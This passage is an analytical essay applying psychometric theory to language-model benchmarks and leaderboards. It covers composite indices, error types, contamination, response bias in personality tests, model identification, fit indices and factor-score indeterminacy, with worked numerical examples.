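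*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) rejects this. Hardin (2017), in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, finds it convincing that constructs exist apart from their measures and that theory determines whether an indicator causes a construct or measures it. Bollen and Diamantopoulos also argue that a construct's meaning can shift from one analysis to another even with reflective indicators. Hardin still thinks their defence leaves questions open.

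Their defence covers the equation with ζ, where the indicators affect something beyond themselves. It is of little use for a leaderboard, because income plausibly raises a person's status, but scoring 80 on a test doesn't make a language model more capable, though whatever produced the score might.

There is a modest defence of the composite scores that leaderboards use. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" and gives professional accreditation as an example. An authority decides what a qualified practitioner must have done, and the result is useful even though nobody discovered it in data. The authority should still give people a reason for the requirements. Kruasom likewise asks the makers of an index to justify its parts and weights and to check how much the results change under other choices. A company could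 defend its weights by pointing to the share of staff time spent on each kind of work. The objections of Borsboom and colleagues then apply mainly if the index's name suggests that it is more than a composite.

### Reading an "intelligence index"

On a formative reading, a higher score on the Intelligence Index means that a system had a higher weighted total across these nine evaluations. That may be enough for a buyer whose needs resemble the mix, but it gives no reason to expect the same lead on a tenth test. The index also cannot explain the nine results, because it is only their weighted sum.

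On a reflective reading, the index estimates something that helps produce all nine results. The leading system should then tend to lead on new tests that depend on the same thing, and "it did well because it is more intelligent" is a possible explanation. These conclusions need evidence beyond the average, such as correlations that fit a single source and gains across the tests when developers improve the supposed ability.

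Artificial Analysis calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". "Synthesis" suits a composite, while "intelligence" invites the reflective reading.

The choice also affects comparisons over time. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its index in August. Version 5.0.1 does not include 𝜏³-Banking, one of the tests in version 4.1.1. On a formative reading, a 63 on the old version and a 63 on the new one therefore measure different things. On a reflective reading, they could be estimates of the same ability, but someone would first have to put them on a common scale, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius.

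## Error: random, specific and shared

The term ε in the one-factor equation can contain random error, error specific to one benchmark, and error shared by several benchmarks. Shared error is easy to mistake for the ability, which also affects scores on several benchmarks.

| Error | Examples | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An easy draw of questions; answers that vary between runs | More items and more runs |
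| Specific | One benchmark's answer format or faulty answer key | More benchmarks |
| Shared | Leaked test data; a format or grader that several benchmarks use | Benchmarks without that fault |

### Random error and reliability

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its developers could have asked. If a language model gets 80 per cent of 200 items right, and the items are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of its score is

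√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Its score on the whole pool could easily be anywhere between 74.5 and 85.5 per cent. Someone who cares only about these 200 items can ignore this error, but it matters to anyone who takes the score as evidence about mathematics in general.

When two models take the same items, an easy set helps both, so the gap between them is more certain than it would be with separate sets. Suppose the models get different results on 20 of the 200 items, with the first model right on 12 and the second on 8. The first model leads by 2 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is still about 2.2 points.

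The formula also assumes that items are independent. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, so at 80 per cent correct the formula would give a standard error of 0.34 points. Paquin and Jain (2026) point out in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that questions within a subject share their source, authors and format. They put the effective sample size closer to 57 than to 14,042. With 57 independent items, the standard error would be 5.3 points.

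A model's answers can also vary from run to run. Averaging over runs removes this error but does nothing about the choice of items.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error:

reliability = 1 − (variance of random error ÷ variance of observed scores)

Suppose the random error on a benchmark has a variance of 8, which is a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If scores across all language models have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 1 − 8/225, or 0.96. Among the leading models, the standard deviation might be only 4 points, which makes the reliability 1 − 8/16, or 0.5. The same benchmark can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones well but rank the leading models poorly.

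Random error also makes tests look less related than they are, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true scores on two tests correlate at 0.9 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.67. A researcher who sees only the 0.67 might conclude that the tests measure quite different abilities. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for this. Paquin and Jain did this for the scientific and non-scientific parts of MMLU and got a corrected correlation of 0.977.

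This correction assumes the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If the tests share an error, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction raises it further. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.75 would become slightly more than 1, which is impossible.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's subjects. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of all the questions contain errors. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions checked had errors, and many of these had the wrong answer marked as correct. Other questions made no sense on their own, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" it does not include.

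Faulty questions lower scores but do not necessarily change rankings. A model that answered every sound question correctly, and never matched the answer key on a faulty one, would score about 93.5 per cent on MMLU. Rankings change when models respond differently to the faulty questions. Gema and colleagues report that one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to joint first in virology after they removed these questions. But only about 43 virology questions were left, and a single answer separated joint first place (93 per cent) from fifth (91 per cent), so random error could explain much of the change in rank.

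Newer and harder benchmarks have more faults. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. Some of this rise may come from the review method, because the reviewers used language models' answers to help identify faulty items.

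The answer key for a programming benchmark is a set of automatic tests, which can reject code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, are seriously flawed.

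OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the unsolvable share at 15 to 24 per cent. Leading models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, so if OpenAI's estimate is right, they must be passing some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes.

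*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) presents a way to find wrong answer keys. It fits two curves to each of 20,986 items, using answers from 114 models. As models become more able, the chance of matching the key rises towards 100 per cent on one curve and falls towards zero on the other. If the second curve fits better, stronger models disagree with the key more often, and the key is probably wrong. A check of the 200 most suspicious items found that 95 per cent were mislabelled, but the check also relied on strong models, so a mistake common to strong models could look like a wrong key.

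Land and Bikel also found that developers copy old items into new benchmarks without correcting them. Mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear this way, sometimes in many variants. An error specific to one benchmark then becomes shared by several.

### Prompts and answer formats

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. Average accuracy fell by as much as 21 per cent. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63 per cent of cases. Some of these changes in ranking were small, since any swap between two models counts.

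They then split the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + variance between versions of the same item

A model that always gets the same items right, whatever the wording, has no variance of the second kind. This kind made up about half the total variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures describe variation within one model's answers, so they do not mean that half the difference between models comes from wording. They are also upper limits on the effect of wording, because each model answered each version only once and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same wording.

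The scoring rule may cause some of the variation in scores between prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 sets of instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under a conventional scoring rule based on the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across instructions fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

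The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also varied the instructions, whereas many of the changes in *Brittlebench* damaged the text of the question. A better scoring rule can mark an answer as correct when it comes in an unexpected form, but it can't fix a wrong answer caused by typos in the question.

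### Errors that several benchmarks share

Shared errors violate the assumption of local independence. Suppose that, among language models of equal ability, 70 per cent get one item right and 60 per cent get another. If the items are locally independent, 42 per cent should get both right (0.7 × 0.6). If 55 per cent do, something other than the ability connects the two items. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found leftover dependence of this kind among items on a public leaderboard under every factor structure they tested.

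Adding more benchmarks doesn't remove a shared error. Suppose n benchmarks each have an error variance of 1, and any two of the errors have a correlation of r. The error in their average has a variance equal to the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n + n(n − 1)r] ÷ n² = r + (1 − r)/n

| Number of benchmarks | Error variance if r = 0 | Error variance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
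| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |

If r = 0.3, the error variance never falls below 0.3, no matter how many benchmarks the researcher adds. The faults of separate benchmarks will average out, as Kearns hopes, only if r is zero.

A shared judge is one source of such errors. Hua and colleagues used a language model as the judge and checked its decisions against people's. But if many benchmarks use the same judge, its biases affect them all. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) lists three known biases: towards the judge's own output, towards answers in a certain position and towards longer answers. Running the judge again won't reveal them. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the randomness setting moved one judge's agreement score by at most 0.6 points, while changing its prompt moved the score by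 more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model.

### Three benchmarks with no common ability

As an extreme example of shared error, suppose three benchmarks, in law, chemistry and chess, have no ability in common. All three have leaked onto the internet, and some language models have trained on more of the leaked material than others. Only exposure to this material links the scores, and each benchmark has a loading of 0.7 on that exposure.

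The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A researcher who knows nothing of the leak fits a one-factor model. It reproduces all three correlations exactly, with a loading of 0.7 for each benchmark. The researcher then calculates composite reliability, the share of variance in the total score that comes from the common factor:

(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7)² ÷ [(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7)² + 3 × 0.51] = 4.41 ÷ 5.94 ≈ 0.74

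The 0.51 is the part of each benchmark's variance that the factor doesn't explain. The factor is exposure to leaked answers, but many researchers would accept a reliability of 0.74 and might call the factor "general reasoning".

A one-factor model with three indicators fits many sets of correlations exactly, so the perfect fit may prove little. Adding a fourth leaked benchmark with the same loading would not expose the mistake, because all six correlations would be 0.49 and would pass Bollen and Ting's test for a single source. More leaked benchmarks would make the result look even better, with ten giving a composite reliability of 0.91. High reliability and good fit show that the scores have something in common but don't show what it is.

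### How much contamination there is

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, is common. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in over 16 per cent of MMLU for Llama 2, an older model from Meta. OpenAI found that three newer models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce some of the original solutions or exact problem details from SWE-bench Verified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a sharp rise in contamination in the month before the paper appeared, so the problem may be getting worse.

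Exposure can help a model pass a test that it otherwise couldn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Wrong answer keys can reveal contamination, since a model that agrees with one may have learned it from the test. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a system trained to judge other models' answers, agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong keys they detected, while similar models agreed with 38 per cent. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had trained on the test items or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

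The leaked-data example works only if some models had more exposure than others. If a leak adds 10 points to every model's score on a benchmark, it changes neither the ranking nor the correlations. Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They first tested their method on 74 models trained with known amounts of contamination. It detected a gain of 0.187 in accuracy (about 19 percentage points) from leaked test items, and almost none in a model trained only on legitimate material. They then applied it to 47 public models and four well-known benchmarks. Contamination was largely uniform across models, so it raised scores but rarely changed the order.

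This makes the extreme example less likely to describe those leaderboards. It applies less to newer benchmarks, which some developers may have trained on and others not. Even uniform contamination matters to someone who wants to know how well a model would do on new problems, rather than which model is best.

### Personality tests that measured response bias

Personality questionnaires provide a real example of shared error that looks like a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the results of 56 language models with those of large groups of people on the same tests of personality and willingness to take risks.

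Their main questionnaire has 300 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5. Some are forward-keyed, so agreement counts towards the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed statement for neuroticism. Others are reverse-keyed, such as "I keep my cool", where agreement counts against it. Meyer and colleagues used this equation for the response of respondent i to statement j:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

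Here m is the midpoint of the scale, 3, and θ is the respondent's trait. The key k is +1 for forward statements and −1 for reversed ones. The bias b is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the statement says, and ε is noise. Two imaginary respondents show how the terms differ:

| Respondent | Trait θ | Bias b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
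| Average, tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

The two respondents look equally anxious on the first statement alone. The second statement distinguishes them because the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction. Respondents' average answers to forward and reversed statements should therefore correlate negatively if the respondents differ mostly in the trait, and positively if they differ mostly in bias.

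For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the language models. The other four traits showed the same contrast. If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation due to trait and bias together. Across the five traits, this share was 81–90 per cent for language models and 9–16 per cent for people. Five models gave the same number for every statement, but the language models' correlations stayed positive when these five were excluded. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were generally less biased than the open-weight models but still more biased than people.

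Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reversed items. A common estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄:

α = k r̄ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

On scales with few or no reversed items, alpha for the language models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was about zero. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. The pattern was similar in tasks where the models chose between lotteries, since some models favoured an option's label whatever the risk. A developer could make a model look more or less neurotic by choosing which items to include.

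*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) finds that repeated tests contain stable information about particular models, although the results vary with language and prompt. Stable differences don't by themselves show that the models have different personalities, because a response bias can be stable too. Meyer and colleagues found that it was, especially within the same kind of test.

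The 81–90 per cent figure is for personality questionnaires and should not be applied to ability benchmarks. A questionnaire has no right answers, so a model that always chooses 5 can appear to have an extreme trait. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly, a model that always chooses A scores only 25 per cent. The figure also describes differences *between* models, so if all the models had the same personality, bias could account for nearly all the variation even though that personality was real.

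### Remedies and their limits

Researchers can reduce shared error by varying the method. They can combine multiple-choice questions with written answers, use several graders and shuffle the order of the options. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), an earlier study found that reordering the options could lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13 per cent. If varied methods reduce the correlation between errors from 0.3 to 0.1, the error variance in an average of ten benchmarks falls from 0.37 to 0.19.

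*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that repeating a prompt shows only whether a result is repeatable, while changing its wording shows whether the result depends on the procedure. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, took the second approach with five models and 6,005 prompt configurations, and found that scores depended strongly on the prompt and that some models were more sensitive than others. Changing the format cannot help if the models have already seen the answers, and it may also change which ability is tested, as when a mathematics question becomes a programming task.

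New items deal with leaked answers more directly. *EsoLang-Bench* describes a comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k, a new set of similar school mathematics problems. Some models did up to 8 per cent better on the old set. Researchers can attribute such a gap to contamination only if they know that the new questions are equally hard, which they can check, for instance, by testing people on both sets. New items also lose this advantage once they are public. Keeping them private delays this, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in MMLU. New items also bring new errors, as OpenAI found when it moved to SWE-Bench Pro.

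Researchers can also include the shared error in the measurement model, either by allowing the errors on two benchmarks to correlate or by adding a second latent variable for the method. The bias term b in Meyer and colleagues' equation does this, and it works because the questionnaire includes reversed statements. The three leaked benchmarks have nothing like reversed statements, so their correlations of 0.49 fit two models equally well. In one, exposure explains the whole correlation. In the other, each benchmark has a loading of 0.5 on a real ability, which contributes 0.25 to each correlation, and shared error contributes the other 0.24.

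## What correlations between scores can and cannot determine

Two explanations fit the correlations between the leaked benchmarks, and testing more language models would not help a researcher choose between them. Psychometricians call a measurement model identified if knowing the exact variances and correlations of the scores, with no sampling error, would leave only one possible value for each of the model's unknowns. Identification depends on the model's equations, so researchers can check it before they test any language models.

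### Counting knowns and unknowns

The usual check starts by counting known and unknown quantities. Scores on p benchmarks give p variances and p(p − 1)/2 covariances. The one-factor equation has two unknowns for each benchmark, its loading and its error variance, once the researcher sets the variance of η to one. The errors add no other unknowns because the standard model, which Kenny (2011) describes in *Single Latent Variable Model*, assumes they are unrelated to one another and to η.

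| Benchmarks | Known variances and covariances | Unknown loadings and error variances | Knowns to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Take a single benchmark on which scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and so a variance of 225. The only equation is

λ² + error variance = 225

If scores on a benchmark have a variance of 225 and ability is scaled to a variance of 1, the squared loading and the error variance must add up to 225. A loading of 13.5 points and an error variance of 42.75 meet this condition, but so do a loading of 5 points and an error variance of 200. The variance could even come entirely from ability or entirely from error. Testing ten thousand more language models would give a more precise estimate of the total variance but wouldn't show how it divides between ability and error.

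Researchers need outside information to separate ability from error in a single score. They can estimate random error from repeated runs, but this doesn't separate the effect of an odd answer format from ability. They can also assume a value for the error variance. Kenny recommends setting it to zero when there is only one indicator, but adds that this needs a theoretical justification. Anyone who treats one benchmark score as a language model's mathematical ability also assumes zero error variance, usually without saying so.

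Adding a second benchmark isn't enough to determine the loadings. Benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.72, so their loadings must multiply to 0.72, but they could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.75 and 0.96. In *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, Romeijn and Williamson (2018) compare this kind of problem to finding x and y from x + y = 1, which has many solutions without a second equation. A researcher could assume the loadings are equal, which would make both about 0.85. Romeijn and Williamson prefer to get the extra information from an experiment.

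Romeijn and Williamson give the example of depression as a hidden cause of fear and loathing, where each of the three is either present or absent. The model has five unknowns: how common depression is, and how likely each feeling is with and without it. The data supply only three independent frequencies. If a treatment makes depression rarer without changing how it affects the feelings, a new round of data adds three frequencies but only one unknown, the new rate of depression. There are then six frequencies and six unknowns, and Romeijn and Williamson show that the solution is unique except in extreme cases.

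The same idea works for A and B. Suppose extra mathematics training brings the weaker language models closer to the stronger ones, so that the variance of A falls from 1 to 0.595 and the covariance of A and B falls from 0.72 to 0.36. Since the covariance comes entirely from η, the variance of η must have halved. A's variance fell by 0.405, which must be half of the part due to η. That part was therefore 0.81 originally, and A's loading is √0.81, or 0.9. This works only if the training doesn't change the loadings or error variances, and practice in A's question style might change them.

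### Three benchmarks give the loadings

With three benchmarks, the researcher can find the loadings without an experiment. Each correlation is the product of two loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂  r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃  r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

Multiplying r₁₂ by r₁₃ gives λ₁²λ₂λ₃, and dividing by r₂₃ removes λ₂λ₃. For A, B and C, with correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, this leaves

λ₁ = √(r₁₂r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃) = √(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56) = √0.81 = 0.9

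In the same way, B's loading is √(0.72 × 0.56 ÷ 0.63), or 0.8, and C's is √(0.63 × 0.56 ÷ 0.72), or 0.7.

Loadings of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 would produce the same correlations, but high values of η would then mean low ability. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto therefore require the researcher to know the sign of one loading. Three correlations also don't always determine three loadings. If C were unrelated to η, its correlations with A and B would both be zero, leaving only the correlation between A and B to determine their two loadings.

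With three benchmarks, the one-factor model fits any non-zero correlations perfectly, whatever produced them, unless they imply an impossible loading or error variance. The product of the three correlations must be positive, as Kenny notes, because otherwise a squared loading would be negative. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 have a positive product but still fail, since they imply a loading of 1.13 and an error variance of −0.28.

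### A fourth benchmark makes the model testable

Benchmark D correlates at 0.54 with A, 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. The researcher can now calculate A's loading in three ways, using B and C, B and D, or C and D. If the model is right, all three answers must agree, and here each is 0.9. In terms of correlations, this is the pattern that Bollen and Ting look for:

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

Here all three products are 0.3024, because each is the product of all four loadings. The two equals signs correspond to the two spare knowns in the table. Spearman used the differences between such products to test his theory of intelligence. The encyclopedia article *Factor Analysis* describes his approach as the basis for much later work.

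Now suppose that C and D correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42, and nothing else changes. The first product rises to 0.432 while the other two stay at 0.3024. The researcher still calculates a loading of 0.90 for A from B and C, but gets 0.75 from C and D. No set of four loadings can reproduce all six correlations, so the one-factor model with independent errors is false.

### What a good fit means

In real data, the products never match the correlations exactly because of sampling error. Software finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations, and researchers then judge whether the remaining gaps are too large. For the altered correlations, the best loadings are 0.87, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.65. They predict a correlation of 0.49 between C and D, compared with 0.60 in the scores.

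Researchers traditionally judge the gaps with a chi-squared test, which estimates how often a true measurement model would leave gaps at least this large by chance. With two spare knowns, they usually reject a measurement model if the statistic is above 5.99. If the altered correlations came from 50 language models, the statistic would be about 3.8, and the test would not reject the false model. With 500 language models, the statistic would be about 38, and the test would reject it. In a large enough sample, the test rejects a measurement model for even a trivial misfit. The test also treats language models as independent cases, although developers often build one from another.

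Researchers therefore also report fit indices, which depend less on sample size. The last column shows these indices for the false one-factor model in a very large sample.

| Index | What it reflects | Usual threshold | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | Misfit per spare known | 0.06 or less | 0.20 |
| Standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) | Typical gap between actual and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less | 0.04 |
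| Comparative fit index (CFI) | Improvement on assuming that the benchmarks are unrelated | 0.95 or more | 0.96 |
| Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) | The same, with a penalty for extra unknowns | 0.95 or more | 0.87 |

The false model passes on SRMR and CFI but fails on RMSEA and TLI. SRMR is low here because it averages one large gap with several small ones. CFI is high because, when all the correlations are this strong, almost any one-factor model fits much better than a model that assumes no relationship. A researcher who reported only SRMR and CFI could claim a good fit.

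If the model passed every threshold, it would nearly reproduce the observed correlations, which would make it plausible but not necessarily true. The benchmarks could still be poor measures of η, because a model in which four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.3 can fit perfectly even though η accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in each.

### Different models, same correlations

A researcher whose model fails will usually try to repair it. At least three repairs reproduce the altered correlations exactly:

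| Model | A | B | C | D | Added link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability; C and D share an error | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Errors of C and D correlate at 0.32 |
| One ability; A and B share an error | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | Errors of A and B correlate at 0.44 |
| Two abilities, one behind A and B, one behind C and D | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | Abilities correlate at 0.84 |

Psychometricians call these equivalent models. All three have nine unknowns and predict the same six correlations, so they score the same on every fit index. But they differ in how many abilities they assume, and A is the best measure of the single ability if C and D share an error but the second best if A and B do. A researcher needs evidence other than these correlations to choose among the models. Finding that C and D took problems from the same archive would favour the model in which they share an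 error. The researcher could then replace the archive problems in D and see whether the extra correlation disappears.

Correlations can also fail to determine the direction of cause and effect. Romeijn and Williamson point out that even if researchers could observe depression directly, the same data could fit depression causing both fear and loathing, fear causing depression and depression causing loathing, or the reverse chain. Treating depression would distinguish these possibilities. Both feelings would change if depression causes both, but only loathing would change if fear comes first, and only fear would change if loathing comes first.

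When a model has several factors, researchers also face the problem of rotation. Suppose that there are three coding benchmarks and three mathematics benchmarks. Two benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.68, and two on different subjects correlate at 0.32. Each row of this table reproduces those correlations:

| Factors | Loadings of coding benchmarks | Loadings of mathematics benchmarks |
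|---|---|---|
| Coding; mathematics (uncorrelated) | 0.80; 0.20 | 0.20; 0.80 |
| General ability; a leaning towards coding (uncorrelated) | 0.71; 0.42 | 0.71; −0.42 |
| Coding; mathematics (correlated at 0.47) | 0.82; 0 | 0; 0.82 |

The language models can be plotted as points on a sheet of paper, with the two factors as the axes. Turning the axes gives every point new coordinates without moving it. A reader might conclude from the top row alone that coding and mathematics are separate abilities, or from the middle row alone that there is a general ability.

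Romeijn and Williamson say that researchers usually choose a rotation by a theoretical criterion, such as tying each factor to its own set of tests, as in the bottom row. Researchers can also use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they decide in advance which loadings are zero. This can make the solution unique, but only because of the zeros they chose.

### The scale and zero of η

Even with a single factor, the scores don't fix the units of η or its zero point, so researchers have to choose them. Doubling every language model's η and halving every loading predicts the same scores. So does adding 5 to every η and lowering each intercept by five times the loading. Setting A's loading to one changes the loadings of A, B and C from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to 1, 0.89 and 0.78, but the predictions stay the same. According to University of Toronto lecture notes, a loading of one is hard to believe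 if taken literally, since it only rewrites the model. Because researchers choose the zero point, an η of zero doesn't mean no ability, and an η of 2 isn't twice as much ability as an η of 1.

### One language model's exact position

Suppose that a researcher has settled all of this and knows the loadings of A, B and C exactly. A language model scores one standard deviation above average on all three. What is its η? The scores supply three equations, but there are four unknowns: η and the three errors. Both rows of this table satisfy all three equations:

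| η | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The best estimate is 1.04, but the scores can't show that it is the true value. Psychometricians call this factor-score indeterminacy. *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* notes that it remains even when every loading is identified, and that it matters when testers use individual scores to select people for jobs or treatments. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* reports that the indeterminacy has no direct effect on estimates of the loadings.

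The size of the problem depends on how well the scores predict η. The squared correlation between the best estimate and η, known as the squared determinacy, is

ρ² = S ÷ (1 + S), where S is the sum of λᵢ² ÷ (1 − λᵢ²)

For A, B and C:

S = 0.81/0.19 + 0.64/0.36 + 0.49/0.51 ≈ 7.00

ρ² ≈ 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875

Each language model's η is its best estimate plus a remainder that is unrelated to the scores. Across all the language models, the estimates have a variance of 0.875 and the remainders a variance of 0.125. Now subtract every remainder instead of adding it, and adjust the errors to compensate. The result is another set of η values that satisfies the model equally well. The correlation between the two sets is

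0.875 − 0.125 = 2ρ² − 1 = 0.75

No two admissible sets can correlate less than this. The formula comes from Louis Guttman (1955), whose work Peeters (2026) discusses in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*.

Rankings can change even when the correlation is 0.75. Suppose language model P has a best estimate of 1.0 and Q has 0.8. Adding remainders of +0.35 for P and −0.35 for Q puts P ahead, 1.35 to 0.45. If the signs are reversed, Q is ahead, 1.15 to 0.65.

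When ρ² is 0.5, two admissible sets may be uncorrelated. Ward shows in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that this can happen with two tests that correlate at one third. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, a study of mental disorders in 18-year-olds, reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between the estimated general factor and the factor itself, and calls them acceptable. By Guttman's formula, the lowest possible correlation between two admissible versions of that factor is 0.38 to 0.58. For the narrower factors left after separating out the general one, the lowest possible correlation ranges from −0.16 to 0.28.

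### Does indeterminacy undermine interpretation?

The argument over this began when E. B. Wilson, reviewing Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*, pointed out that many different variables could serve equally well as *g*, Spearman's general intelligence. According to Steiger's *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (1979), psychologists debated the problem into the early 1930s, lost sight of it as models with several factors became popular, and then repeated many of the same arguments in the 1970s.

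Critics think it makes little sense to ask what "the" factor is if very different variables satisfy the same equations. Peeters agrees that the loadings alone do not determine what η means. By contrast, Ward cites Roderick McDonald's view that a factor is unique but unknown. The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty, which researchers should report as a range. Romeijn and Williamson take a similar view. For the language model with a best estimate of 1.04, a 95 per cent range would run from about 0.35 to 1.73, assuming normal distributions. Peeters accepts that researchers should report the uncertainty but denies that this removes the problem, partly because the best estimates vary less than η is supposed to.

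Bartholomew's answer seems good enough for comparing language models, since a range shows when a ranking is unreliable, but it helps less with interpretation. The remainder is unrelated to A, B or C, but it could be related to anything else. One admissible version of η might predict success at writing new proofs much better than another, and the three scores would give no reason to call either one mathematical ability.

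The most practical reply is to add good indicators. The mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the undetermined part of *g* vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit, and Peeters proves a more general version. The table shows the lowest possible correlation between two admissible sets of η values:

| Benchmarks | All loadings 0.5 | All loadings 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.48 |
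| 10 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Bollen makes the same point with loadings of 0.7. The article gives squared correlations of 0.94 for ten indicators and 0.99 for fifty, but its formula gives 0.91 and 0.98. Peeters doubts that ordinary questionnaires have enough items and thinks the factor model works best with hundreds or thousands of indicators.

Hayduk and Littvay advise nearly the opposite. They say that one or two of the best indicators are often enough and that more than three are rarely worthwhile. They are interested in theories about how several latent variables affect one another, and they think long lists of indicators leave researchers with too few latent variables. Someone who wants to place individual language models on one scale has more reason to follow Peeters.

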